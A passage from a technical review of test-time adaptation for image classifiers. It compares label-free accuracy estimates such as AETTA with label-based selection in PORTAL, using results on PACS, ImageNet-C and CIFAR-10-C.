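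Existing label-free signals therefore work only under particular conditions. Low entropy, for example, can indicate either accuracy or collapse, and the concentration measure used for ASR's resets is similarly ambiguous. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy from how often the adapted model's predictions change when parts of the network are randomly switched off. A collapsed model can make consistent predictions that are wrong, so *AETTA* adjusts the estimate for failed adaptation. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points closer to the true accuracy than those of four alternatives, and it used them to decide when to restore a failing model. Such an estimate can help detect damage, but it depends on an assumption about how disagreement between predictions relates to error.

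Forecasters have better evidence because they can use observed outcomes, as SWIFT does, but they need enough outcomes. In the market study, six years of daily results were too few to tell most of the methods apart.

When someone can label a few inputs, the most useful ones to label are those on which the candidate models disagree. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) applies this idea in PORTAL, which chooses between the frozen model and several adapted versions for each batch. Each label tests every candidate at once, and PORTAL stops requesting labels when the remaining ones could not change its choice or would add too little accuracy to justify collecting them.

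One test on PACS used a network trained on photographs. Refreshing the statistics and averaging over mirrored images worked well when the images arrived in mixed order. When images of the same class arrived together, this method's accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the frozen model. PORTAL avoided this drop but, at 51.3%, barely improved on the frozen model. In a separate test on PACS, another intervention lowered accuracy by 5.8 points when applied to every batch, but raised it by 2.3 points when three labels per batch were used to decide where to apply it. About half a point of that gain came from including the labelled images in the score.

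When adaptation usually helps, choosing whether to adapt on each batch can give lower accuracy than always adapting. On ImageNet-C, Zhang and colleagues started from a model that was already adapting with a few labels. Applying an extra intervention to every batch gained 1.4 points, while using labels to choose the batches gained only 0.6. On CIFAR-10-C, always adapting reached 79.7% accuracy without labels, while PORTAL reached 79.3% with about 612 labels.
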